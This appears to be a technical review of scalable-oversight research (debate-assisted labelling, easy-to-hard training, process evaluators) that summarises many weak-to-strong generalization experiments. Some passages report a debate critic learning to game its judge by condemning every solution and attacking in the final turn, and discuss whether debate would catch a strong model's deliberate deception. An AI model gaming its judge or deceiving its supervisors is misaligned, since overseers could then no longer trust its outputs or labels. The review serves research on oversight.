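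A likely explanation is that teachers who read the same bad argument make the same mistake. Suppose each of four teachers would normally give a correct answer a probability of 0.8, but reading one persuasive false argument lowers this to 0.2. If all four read it, their average, which is used as the label, is 0.2. If only one does, the label is 0.65, which still favours the correct answer.

The experiment lacks an important comparison with four varied teachers that don't debate. An earlier study suggests that these might do nearly as well. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues trained seven medium-sized GPT-2 teachers on different random samples of SciQ and combined their answers without any debate. Compared with a single teacher, this raised the accuracy of a GPT-2-large student from 71.7% to 72.7% and of a GPT-2-XL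 student from 73.0% to 73.8%. These gains are about the size of Lang and colleagues' 1.1 points. Combining 17 of the smallest GPT-2 models as teachers improved the labels by 2.8 points but left the GPT-2-XL student's accuracy unchanged at 68.2%. The two studies differ in their models and capability gaps, so this doesn't settle how much of Lang and colleagues' gain is due to averaging.

Lang and colleagues tried different numbers of teachers on SciQ and AnthropicHH. Four did clearly better than three, and five or six did about the same as four. They also tried debates of up to six turns, and accuracy fell steadily after the third turn. They attribute the drop to Qwen-14B's trouble following its instructions as the transcript grew.

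### Comparisons with consultancy and market-making

Lang and colleagues also replaced the debates with two kinds of one-sided argument. In consultancy, a consultant argues for an answer picked at random. In market-making, which Evan Hubinger proposed, the strong model argues for whichever answer the plain teacher rejected, to try to change the teacher's answer.

| Text given to the teachers | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
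|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain fine-tuning) | 91.5 | 88.0 | 88.2 |
| Consultancy | 91.5 | 87.8 | 88.3 |
| Market-making | 91.6 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| One debate, one teacher | 91.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Four debates, four teachers | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 |

The one-sided methods, consultancy and market-making, did not help overall, and both made the student slightly worse on BoolQ. However, they ran for one turn while the debates ran for three, so the teachers had less to read. It is also unclear from the paper whether consultancy and market-making had four teachers with four different texts. If they had only one, the fair comparison is with a single debate, which scores 0.1 to 0.6 points higher.

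Another problem with market-making is that the side the strong model takes reveals the plain teacher's verdict, which is right 90% of the time on SciQ. A new teacher could do well by rejecting whatever the strong model argues for, but it would then be little more than a copy of the plain teacher. Lang and colleagues don't test whether this happens, but it would explain why the market-making students scored about the same as those trained without arguments.

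### The teachers' own accuracy is missing

Lang and colleagues use the plain Qwen-7B teacher's accuracy as the baseline for every PGR and never report how accurate the debate-reading teachers were, so it is impossible to tell whether the student only benefited from better labels or also became more accurate than those labels. If the four teachers together were right on 92.5% of SciQ questions, the student's 92.6% would be only 0.1 points above the accuracy of its labels, and its PGR measured from that baseline would be 11%. If they were right on 91%, its PGR would be two thirds.

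Whether debate improves the labels or the student's generalization from them may not matter to a developer who only wants an accurate student. It matters a great deal for predicting what will happen with a stronger student, because the two can fail for different reasons. The debate transcripts contain the strong model's own knowledge, so some of what it learns as the student may be facts it already knew and passed to itself through the teachers.

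### What the labels cost

With three turns and four seeds, each item takes twelve generations from the strong model, Qwen-14B. The teachers need debates both for the items they train on and for the items they label, so a dataset of 20,000 items requires 240,000 generations, whereas plain fine-tuning requires none. The debate method also trains and runs four teachers instead of one, and their inputs are longer. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that the approach takes a lot of computation, although they ran all of it on a single machine with eight A100 processors.

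| Method | Strong-model generations | SciQ accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0 | 91.5% |
| One teacher, one debate | 60,000 | 91.7% |
| Four teachers, same debate | 60,000 | 91.8% |
| Four teachers, four debates | 240,000 | 92.6% |

Limiting the debate to one critique per teacher would cut the number of generations by two-thirds, to 80,000. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave judges almost all the benefit of a full debate, but they did not train a model on the resulting labels, so nobody knows whether the students would be as good.

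Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated debate training by generating several candidate arguments and keeping the ones the judge favoured. They also found that less optimization was needed, since optimizing only the answers against a fixed critic worked as well, within the margin of error, as optimizing both sides. However, where this selection began to exploit the judge's mistakes, extra rounds of debate reduced the problem. Lang and colleagues' debaters were not rewarded for persuading anyone, which may be one reason extra turns didn't help them.

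Using debate to supply rewards during training, instead of fixed labels, can slow learning. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems, so debate took longer to reach its best accuracy. Separate weights for the two roles would also have doubled the memory needed.

### When the teacher has no training on debates

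Sang and colleagues had tried debate-assisted labelling in 2024, also on SciQ, and found no benefit. Their teacher was Qwen-1.8B-chat, which had no training on the task or on debates. Two copies of Qwen-7B argued for opposite verdicts and rewrote their explanations twice after reading each other's. The teacher read the latest pair of explanations and answered yes or no, and a Qwen-7B student was then trained on 5,000 of its answers.

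| Help for the teacher | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| Debate, one round | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Debate, two rounds | 66.2% | 82.2% |
| Debate, three rounds | 66.7% | 82.2% |
| Background knowledge | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| Background knowledge, eleven runs combined | 76.8% | 85.1% |

One round of debate made the teacher 3.4 points worse. Later rounds recovered most of the loss, and the differences remaining after the third round are small enough to be due to chance. In one example, the question was what organic chemistry studies, and the proposed answer was hydrogen. The teacher correctly rejected this answer when working alone, but accepted it after reading one explanation that hydrogen is the most abundant element in living things and another that organic chemistry is about compounds containing carbon.

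Sang and colleagues suggest that the debaters followed instructions poorly, that the arguments were too long for such a small teacher, and that debate may not suit questions with definite factual answers. Lang and colleagues' gain on the same dataset is some evidence against the last explanation. However, their teachers were larger and had trained on thousands of debates with correct labels, and either difference could explain the better result.

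The last two rows of the table are more useful to a practitioner. In both, the strong model wrote background knowledge about the question without arguing for a side, and the teacher then judged the answer. This improved the teacher by 7.3 points and the student by 2.2. It took one generation per item, compared with six for a three-round debate. Combining eleven runs improved the teacher by another 1.9 points but the student by only 0.3.

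Debate transcripts also contain background knowledge. In the electromagnet debate from Lang and colleagues' paper, for example, both sides explain how the magnet works. Some of the teachers' improvement may have come from such facts rather than from the contest between the debaters. Lang and colleagues did not test giving the teachers a plain explanation instead of a debate, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

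Debate gives the teacher an opponent who can object when a strong model's explanation is deliberately misleading. But in both of these experiments the strong model was an ordinary pretrained model with no aim of its own, and it argued for falsehoods only when the prompt told it to. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether debate would protect a teacher from deliberate deception by the model.

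### Wider gaps and related tests

Lang and colleagues describe the narrow gap between their 7B teacher and 14B student as a limitation, and suggest trying a 72B model. They also note that their models differ only in size, whereas future models may also differ from their supervisors in reasoning and planning. There appears to be no published replication of their method from 2025 or 2026, and no test of it across a wider gap.

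The same three researchers studied wider gaps with a different method in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025). They trained the student, Qwen-14B, to predict whether it could answer a question correctly. If it predicts that it can, it trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The paper cites the debate method but does not include it in the comparison.

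| Teacher on SciQ | Teacher's accuracy | Plain fine-tuning | Selective method | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.7 | 77.9 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 83.8 | 88.1 | 90.6 | 93.4 |

With the Qwen-1.8B teacher, the selective method's PGR is 70.8%, a little below debate's 76.5%, but its gain over plain fine-tuning is 2.5 points, compared with 1.1 for debate. This shows that the same student and questions could support a much more informative test of debate. The larger gain isn't evidence that the selective method is better, because there was more room for improvement and the method needs correct answers from another dataset to train the model's estimate of what it knows.

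The result of that test is hard to predict. A weaker teacher makes more mistakes that could be corrected, but it may be less able to follow the arguments, as Sang and colleagues' teacher was. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when teacher and student were close in size, though its method does not involve debate. A gain between a 7B and a 14B model may therefore shrink as the size gap widens.

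Two related experiments train strong models on the results of debates, though neither repeats this one. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) had pairs of 7B vision models debate questions about images whenever they disagreed, each defending the answer it chose. The judge could not see the image and relied on the debaters' descriptions and arguments. Adhikari and Lapata then fine-tuned vision models on the judge's written reasoning and tested them on a dataset left out of training. The table shows average accuracy across three datasets.

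| Model | Before | Trained on consultancy | Trained on debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 52.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 63.2% | 65.0% | 67.5% |

These gains of 6.8 and 4.3 points are much larger than Lang and colleagues', and they required no correct labels. But the judge was a 32B reasoning model whose only weakness was that it could not see the images, so much of what the 7B models learned could be its way of reasoning. That would not fully explain the gains, because the same judge wrote the consultancy texts, which helped far less. Debate also let the judge draw on two vision models per question, one of which was often better than the model being trained.

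*RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider gap between judge and debaters in reinforcement learning, with Llama 3.1 8B judging Qwen3-30B models on competition mathematics. Training with debate produced more accurate solutions than training with consultancy, but less accurate ones than training on correct answers. These results come from one random seed, and the researchers say they worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts.

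Meanwhile the judge was rejecting more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn everything in emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, the critic would first agree with the solution and then attack it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. Accuracy still kept rising, probably because this kind of training compares several solutions to the same problem, so a judge that has become harsh towards all of them can still reward the best one. Fixed labels don't provide this protection, so if a harsh critic leads the teacher to mark most correct answers as wrong, the student in Lang and colleagues' pipeline would learn to do the same.

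### Testing the labels before training a student

Most of these uncertainties concern the labels, so a developer can resolve them before training a student. A few thousand items with known answers are enough to train four teachers with no extra text, four with different background explanations, and four with different debates. The developer then compares the three groups' averaged labels on items that no teacher was trained on.

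Suppose a single teacher is right on 80% of these items, four teachers with no extra text on 83%, four with explanations on 87% and four with debates on 88%. Averaging and background knowledge would then account for seven of the eight points gained, and debate would add one point while requiring three times as many generations as the explanations. The extra generations might still be worthwhile if the developer suspects that the strong model's explanations are unreliable. The developer can test whether debate helps in that case by instructing the strong model to include false claims in some of the explanations, telling one debater to make the same claims, and comparing how much accuracy each set of teachers loses.

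## Training on easy problems to solve hard ones

Debate tries to improve the labels on questions the supervisor finds hard. Easy-to-hard training leaves those questions without labels and uses only reliable labels for easier ones. (Some methods mix this with weak labels, for example by training weak teachers on easy data and combining them by boosting.)

A student trained this way can't copy a teacher's mistakes on hard problems, because it never sees a teacher's answers to those problems. But it may learn a method that works only on easy ones. For example, a pupil who has only seen equations with small whole-number solutions might learn to try 1, 2, 3 and so on until one fits. This method solves every equation the pupil has seen, but fails when the solution is a fraction.

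### What makes a problem hard

There are many ways to decide which problems are easy. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used seven measures:

- the school grade at which pupils can usually answer the question
- an expert's rating from 1 to 3
- the type of thinking required, from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument
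- the number of words in the question
- the number of characters in the answer
- the number of reasoning steps
- model loss, or how badly a set of models predicts the answer after training on increasing amounts of data

Models scored lower on harder questions by every one of these measures, so each captures some real aspect of difficulty. But the measures correlated only weakly with each other, because questions can be hard for different reasons. A question about an obscure chemical may need university-level knowledge but only one step of reasoning, while adding up a long shopping bill takes many steps but only primary-school arithmetic.

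People and models disagree even more about what is hard. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty for models with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and chooses the values that best explain which models got which questions right:

probability of a correct answer = σ(θ − β)

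Here σ is the logistic function, as in the formula for reward models. Kordi and colleagues took public results from more than 4,300 models on each of six benchmarks and compared the estimated difficulties with human measures of difficulty. A correlation of 1 would mean that both put the questions in the same order.

| Human measure | Benchmark | Correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
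| Answer length | MATH | 0.56 |
| Reasoning steps | GSM8K | 0.49 |
| Reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Answer length | MMLU-Pro | −0.28 |

The first figure is the highest found for any measure. The number of reasoning steps predicts difficulty fairly well on one set of mathematics problems but not at all on another.

Difficulty for people determines which problems they can label reliably, and difficulty for the model probably affects how far the training carries over. If the two are only loosely related, the problems that people find easy will include many that the model finds hard, which should help the training carry over. But in that case, when an experiment trains on lower school grades and tests on higher ones, the test problems may not be much harder for the model than the training problems.

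### Training directly on easy answers

Hase and colleagues used four sets of questions: ARC (school science, unrelated to the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles), high-school and college science and mathematics from MMLU, trivia that requires combining several facts, and the GSM8K word problems. Their main model was Llama 2 70B. They showed it eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, trained a linear classifier on top of it, or fine-tuned a small number of added parameters. The last two methods used 160 examples. For each method, they compared giving the model easy examples with giving it hard ones, and tested it only on hard questions.

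Their measure is the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

SGR = (easy-trained − zero-shot) / (hard-trained − zero-shot)

If the model scores 50% on hard questions with no examples, 58% after training on easy ones and 60% after training on hard ones, the SGR is 80%. SGR uses the strong model's zero-shot score as its baseline, where PGR uses the weak teacher's score. It is just as unreliable as PGR when the gap between the baseline and the score after training on hard questions is narrow.

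The SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. On ARC and MMLU, easy examples in the prompt worked as well as hard ones. Fine-tuning on GSM8K gave the weakest results. Model size made little difference: the SGR on MMLU was near 100% for Llama 2 models from 7B to 70B.

Ten examples can't teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues conclude that the easy examples elicit knowledge it already has. They also tested whether the examples only showed the model how to format its answers, by using trivially simple questions in the same format. The results changed with the difficulty of the examples, so format wasn't the whole explanation.

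Easy labels can be the better choice even when hard ones are available, because hard questions are expensive to label and experts often get them wrong. On sufficiently specialised physics questions, people who have or are studying for doctorates can be wrong up to 40% of the time. Hase and colleagues first assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, so 20 hard labels cost the same as 40 easy ones. For the same money, training on easy labels gave better results on hard questions more often than not. They then compared equal numbers of easy and hard labels, assuming that the hard ones were wrong twice as often. On MMLU, easy data was better once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Both two-to-one ratios are assumptions, so a developer would need to repeat the comparison with real costs and error rates.

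Transfer weakened when the training questions became very easy. On college science questions, the SGR was 74% with examples from eighth grade and 57% with examples from third grade, when pupils are about eight. Even 57% is surprisingly high for such a large jump in difficulty. But Hase and colleagues acknowledge two limitations: people could answer all the test questions, and the models may have seen some of them in pretraining.

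### Easy training on competition mathematics

Sun and colleagues used a harder test, in which the model must write a full solution instead of picking from a few options. They treated levels 1 to 3 of MATH as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They fine-tuned Llemma, an open model for mathematics, on solutions written by ChatGPT, and tested it on 500 problems from all five levels. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

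| Model and method | Trained on levels 1–3 | Trained on all levels |
|---|---|---|
| 34B, one solution | 32.2 | 35.4 |
| 34B, most common answer of 256 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| 7B, one solution | 30.0 | 31.4 |
| 7B, most common answer of 256 | 42.4 | 41.6 |

Training on easy problems came close to training on all levels in every row. The largest gap was 3.2 points, or 16 problems, and some of it may be because the model trained on all levels had roughly twice as many problems. With a different set of training solutions, written by an early version of GPT-4, the gap for the 34B model was only 0.8 points. Sun and colleagues suspect that those poorer solutions taught the model little more than a format.

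The 7B model did badly on hard problems, which these averages don't show. Of the 262 hard problems in the test (levels 4 and 5), it solved 39 (14.9%) after easy training, 36 (13.7%) after training on all levels and 40 (15.3%) after training on hard problems alone. Easy training did as well as hard training here mainly because neither helped much.

All these scores are now history, since later models solve far more of MATH. The comparisons between training methods are what remain useful.

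### Outcome and process evaluators

Sun and colleagues compared two kinds of evaluator, both trained only on the easy problems.

An outcome evaluator learns to predict whether a solution is correct. It was trained on 32 solutions that the model wrote for each easy problem, each labelled by whether its final answer was right. A process evaluator learns to predict whether each step is correct, so it needs a label for every step. In PRM800K, a dataset from OpenAI, people wrote those labels. In Math-Shepherd, a program estimated them by having a model continue from each step several times and counting how often it reached the right answer.

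Process evaluators seem well suited to harder problems. A level 5 solution may be longer than a level 2 solution, but many of its steps are similar, such as multiplying both sides of an equation by 12. A process evaluator can also score an unfinished solution, as the pair of small models does in small-model search.

Sun and colleagues also trained a third evaluator on both kinds of label. They measured how often each one judged steps and final answers correctly:

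| Evaluator | Steps | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| Process | 80.4% | 63.5% |
| Combined | 79.8% | 74.4% |

The combined evaluator was also the best at picking solutions when trained on human step labels. It had no clear advantage with the Math-Shepherd labels, perhaps because those already come from final answers.

The step scores then have to be combined into one score for the solution. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, their minimum is 0.5, but their product is 0.405 because every score below 1 lowers it. Sun and colleagues got the best results using the product for weighted voting and the minimum for best-of-n.

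### Best-of-n and weighted voting

Both of these methods re-rank solutions, which means the generator writes many and the evaluator helps to choose between them. Best-of-n takes the solution with the highest score. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer and takes the answer with the highest total. Suppose a model writes seven solutions to a problem whose correct answer is 12:

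| Answer | Evaluator's scores | Votes | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 0.7, 0.6 | 2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A simple majority vote picks 18, a common wrong answer. Best-of-n picks 20 because the evaluator overrated one bad solution. Weighted voting picks 12, which has fewer votes than 18 but much higher scores, and more votes than 20.

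In a real example from Sun and colleagues, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to travel the length of a hallway, and the problem is to find the hallway's length in metres. The most common answer was 36, with 139 votes, from solutions that mixed up hours and seconds. The correct answer, 10, had 99 votes, but the solutions that reached it had a total score of 23.7, compared with 11.3 for the others, so weighted voting selected the correct answer.

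Weighted voting beat best-of-n in the experiments, probably because a single overrated solution has less effect on the result. It also beat a plain majority vote, by a wider margin on hard problems than on easy ones. With 1,024 solutions per problem, re-ranking brought the 34B model to 52.5% on the whole test. Some of that score comes from sampling so many solutions, since a majority vote over 256 solutions reached 43.4% or 46.0%, depending on the training data.

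A 7B evaluator also improved the 34B generator's answers, which is encouraging for weak-to-strong supervision. The benefit varied by subject and was smallest for counting and probability. Re-ranking can't help when the generator never writes a correct answer, which was the case for many level 5 problems.

### Reinforcement learning and the hard-level results

An evaluator can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, which improves the model so that it no longer has to write hundreds of solutions. Sun and colleagues tried this with the 7B model, using proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO). In PPO, the model writes solutions and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse solutions, and its iterative version repeats this with new solutions from the updated model. Correct final answers were available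 only for easy problems, so any reward on hard ones came from the process evaluator.

| Training after fine-tuning on easy solutions | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| PPO, easy problems, final answers only | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| PPO, all problems, with evaluator | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| Iterative DPO, easy problems, with evaluator | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
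| Iterative DPO, all problems, with evaluator | 49.6 | 10.7 | 29.2 |

The headline result of 34.0% is slightly better than the 33.0% that the previous best method reached with supervision at every level. Reinforcement learning helped the model solve 26 more problems, but 23 of them were easy ones, at levels 1 to 3. On the hard problems, the model went from 39 correct answers to 42 out of 262. That gain of 1.1 percentage points could easily be chance, because the standard error of a 16% score on 262 problems is about 2.3 points.

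The fourth row casts some doubt on the idea that an evaluator can teach a model to solve hard problems, because iterative DPO reached the same scores without training on any. When it did train on hard problems, it solved only 28 of them. The evaluator may not be the cause, because iterative DPO still scored only 12.2% on hard problems when the researchers supplied the correct final answers for them.

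The weaker starting model, trained on PRM800K, improved more. PPO with the evaluator raised its hard-level accuracy from 12.2% to 14.9%. But PPO with only the final answers to easy problems reached 14.1%, so the evaluator and the hard problems together added two correct answers.

Sun and colleagues also chose when to stop training by measuring accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels, which a developer who can't label hard problems couldn't do.

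In another experiment, on programming, the researchers trained an outcome evaluator on introductory problems from the APPS dataset, then used it to choose among 16 programs for each harder problem. In the table, a program counts as correct only if it passes every test.

| 34B model | Interview problems (300) | Competition problems (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy training, one program | 6.0% | 1.0% |
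| Easy training, best of 16 | 10.7% | 3.0% |
| At least one correct program in 16 | 18.3% | 8.0% |

The gain on interview problems is worthwhile, but on competition problems it is only two programs in a hundred. The last row shows the best score any evaluator could reach by choosing from 16 programs.

### Wider difficulty gaps

Kordi and colleagues challenge the earlier optimism about training on easy problems. They sorted the problems in each of six benchmarks by how hard they are for models and divided them into ten equal groups. They then fine-tuned a model on one group and tested it on the other nine. They used seven Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

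Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty, and the benefit shrank as the gap grew. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a model trained on the easiest group did well on neighbouring groups, but its performance dropped quickly from about the middle of the range. With large gaps, some models did worse than with no training. On ARC, there was almost no transfer in either direction. On GSM8K, transfer was moderate for Qwen models and mostly absent for Llama.

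Much of the conflict with Hase and colleagues may come from how each study defines "easy". Kordi and colleagues point out that the questions that are hardest for models include some that people find very easy, so earlier studies may not have properly separated easy questions from hard ones. This is a fair criticism of those studies as tests of generalization, but it matters less to a developer, who can only choose problems that people can label and benefits if some of them are hard for the model.

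The experiments differ in other ways too. Kordi and colleagues retrained every parameter for five passes through the data, and on four of the six benchmarks each group had fewer than 140 questions. Such heavy training on so little data could damage a model that was already good at the task. They also tested only models that answer questions, so we can learn little from their results about Sun and colleagues' evaluators.

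Reinforcement learning on easy problems follows a similar pattern. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025; a different Sun) generated mathematics problems by computer, which let them control the difficulty exactly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems from the two lowest levels, with rewards for correct answers. On logic puzzles, accuracy started at 30% and rose by 61 points at the trained levels and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the trained levels but only 8 on harder problems. On finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, accuracy rose from 6% to 10% at level 3 but stayed at 3% at level 5. Extending the training to level 4 didn't help at level 5 either.

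The kind of added difficulty seems to matter as much as the amount. Sun, Hu and colleagues found little improvement on problems that combined two separately trained skills, and almost none on problems that required a new approach. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports better results for combined skills in a programming task about objects bouncing inside boxes. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 60% to 70% of problems with new combinations, such as a moving box with gravity, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the problems with an entirely new kind of motion. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), models that learned to solve Rubik's Cubes scrambled with three turns also solved some scrambled with four or five, which are harder versions of the same problem.

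*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a method that starts with labels for an easy 10% of the data, then has the model improve itself over several rounds. It reports gains in mathematics of 7.7%, 12.1% and 3.5% for three small models, as well as gains on science questions. These are averages over whole benchmarks, and Sun and colleagues' results show that an average can easily rise while performance on the hard problems barely changes.

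Training on hard problems directly isn't a simple alternative. The usual form of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem, so if every attempt fails, there is nothing to learn from. In Sun and colleagues' PRM800K experiments, PPO on hard problems alone reached 9.2% at levels 4 and 5, while PPO on easy problems reached 14.1%. Researchers have tried several ways around this, but most of them need more than easy labels:

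- Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, begin with easy tasks and gradually move to hard ones. They found that easy tasks are important at the start, but that the model overfits to them unless they fade out. The later stages still need a reward for hard tasks.
- *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) took 98 mathematics problems that a model always failed and gave it a simpler problem that required the same missing skill. The model then solved 78 of them at least once. To find the missing skill, though, the method starts from a solution to the hard problem.
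- *VeriGate* (2026) adds rewards for individual steps, so a model can learn from attempts that all end in a wrong answer. This worked better than rewarding final answers alone on problems the model had always failed. But some wrong solutions also got high step scores, and these tended to be longer.

A developer can measure how quickly transfer weakens as problems get harder, using only problems that people can label. If labels are reliable up to level 3, the developer can train on level 1 and test on levels 2 and 3. An SGR that falls from 90% at level 2 to 60% at level 3 would suggest little transfer to level 5. The test is worth repeating with problems sorted by how often the strong model solves them, since school grade or competition level may not reflect which problems are hard for the model.

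### Evaluators on harder problems

Sun and colleagues concluded from re-ranking results that evaluators carry over to hard problems better than generators do. But a process evaluator can re-rank solutions well without being good at finding mistakes. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that models often reach the right answer by faulty steps. An evaluator gets credit in best-of-n re-ranking for choosing such a solution, although a process evaluator should reject it.

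*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested error-finding directly. Experts marked the first mistake, if there was one, in 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share with a faulty step rose from 3.5% on GSM8K to 18.8% on MATH, and to 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of mostly olympiad problems. A correct final answer is therefore much weaker evidence of sound reasoning on a hard problem than on an easy one, and an outcome evaluator trained only on easy problems has little chance to learn this.

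The evaluators also got worse as the problems got harder. *ProcessBench* scores them with a version of F1 that combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on sound ones, so an evaluator that approves everything scores zero. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) gives the scores by difficulty:

| Evaluator | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
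| 7B, trained on Math-Shepherd labels | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| o1-mini, given instructions only | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The first two evaluators trained on problems no harder than those in MATH. Their decline fits the idea that the ability to evaluate carries over only partly to harder problems, but it could also be because harder problems have longer solutions, with more places for mistakes. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model, declined much less. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what problems it trained on, so we can't conclude from its score that training on easy problems is enough. The result does suggest that a capable model with instructions may be a better evaluator than a small one trained to evaluate.

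*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) is more positive. It reports that a 1.5B evaluator trained only on MATH did better on olympiad problems than a rival of the same size, and calls this strong generalization from easier to harder problems. However, evaluators of this kind find so few of the mistakes that doing better than a rival doesn't show much.

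### Whether checking is easier than solving

The case for evaluators starts from the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. For example, anyone can check a completed Sudoku grid in a minute or two. Computer scientists have proved versions of this idea for particular tasks. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) constructs a task in which a program can quickly check any piece of text, but producing an acceptable piece is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every large case.

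A language model can learn to check answers to a problem without learning to solve it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained to check whether a route through a network visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. The model learned to recognise correct routes but not to produce them.

Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that producing an answer gets easier as the number of correct answers grows, while checking may stay hard. For example, a model asked for two networks with different structures can draw one with five links and one with six, but deciding whether two arbitrary networks have the same structure can be much harder.

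Checking an answer to a factual question may also be no easier than producing one, because a model that doesn't know when a treaty was signed may not recognise the right year either. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a study in which Qwen-2 was no better at checking answers to factual questions than at producing them. The paper argues that models are often better at checking facts than producing them, but that how much better depends on the kind of task and how well the model knows the fact.

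Mathematics, where most of the easy-to-hard evidence comes from, lies somewhere in between. Checking a final answer by substituting it into an equation is easy, but checking every step of an olympiad solution is hard. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level training who only had to find mistakes, but they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve the problem themselves. The researchers had to give them reference solutions, and still discarded about 30% of the cases because the annotators couldn't agree or their verdicts conflicted with the known answer.

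Easy-to-hard training assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing it, and also that an evaluator trained on easy problems can check hard ones. The second assumption may not hold even where the first does, and the *ProcessBench* results are a reason to doubt it. Someone who has learned to check arithmetic can't necessarily check calculus, although checking calculus may be easier than doing it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) also notes that choosing answers with a learned evaluator raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct.

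### Learning the wrong feature

The experiments so far used benchmarks in which difficulty was the main thing that changed between training and testing. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used more realistic hard data in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They trained a linear classifier on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 models, using easy true-or-false statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then tested it on much harder material, alongside several methods that need no labels.

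One test involved classifying political statements as true or false. The classifier's outputs matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth, probably because the model represents politics more prominently than truth. The classifier was trained on easy statements about numbers, which have no political leaning, so training did not penalise it for relying on that leaning. Most methods also lost more than ten points of accuracy on GSM8K when the prompt mentioned that somebody agreed with one of the solutions.

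Another test mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions, but every method was almost equally confident about both.

Easy-to-hard training did best at detecting malicious computer commands when the other methods had only safe or almost entirely safe examples to learn from. With the 70B model, it reached an AUROC of 0.87, while no other method got above 0.75. With the 8B model, it reached only 0.67. The method had an advantage because its classifier never trained on the commands, so it didn't matter how few were malicious.

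Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuned models or evaluators like those of Sun and colleagues, which may cope better. But these could fail in the same way if hard problems contain a misleading feature that the easy ones lack, and nobody would notice without correct answers to some of the hard problems. A few dozen expert answers may be too few to train on but enough to reveal such a failure, so a developer who can get only that many should keep them for testing.

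## Steering a large model with small ones as it writes

Easy-to-hard training relies on an evaluator trained on labelled solutions. Zhou and colleagues get a similar score without training an evaluator, by steering the large model with the difference between a small model's tuned and untuned versions.

### Deriving the score

The score comes from a standard description of fine-tuning on preferences. Training should increase the reward r that the model's responses earn. It should also keep the model close to the original, because a model that pursues only reward can end up writing strange text. Training therefore looks for the model π that maximizes:

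average reward − β × KL(π, original model)

The KL term measures the drift from the original model, and β sets the penalty for it. This problem has an exact solution. For a prompt x and a response y:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the untuned model, π\* is the tuned one, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

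r(x, y) = β × [log π\*(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] + β × log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt.

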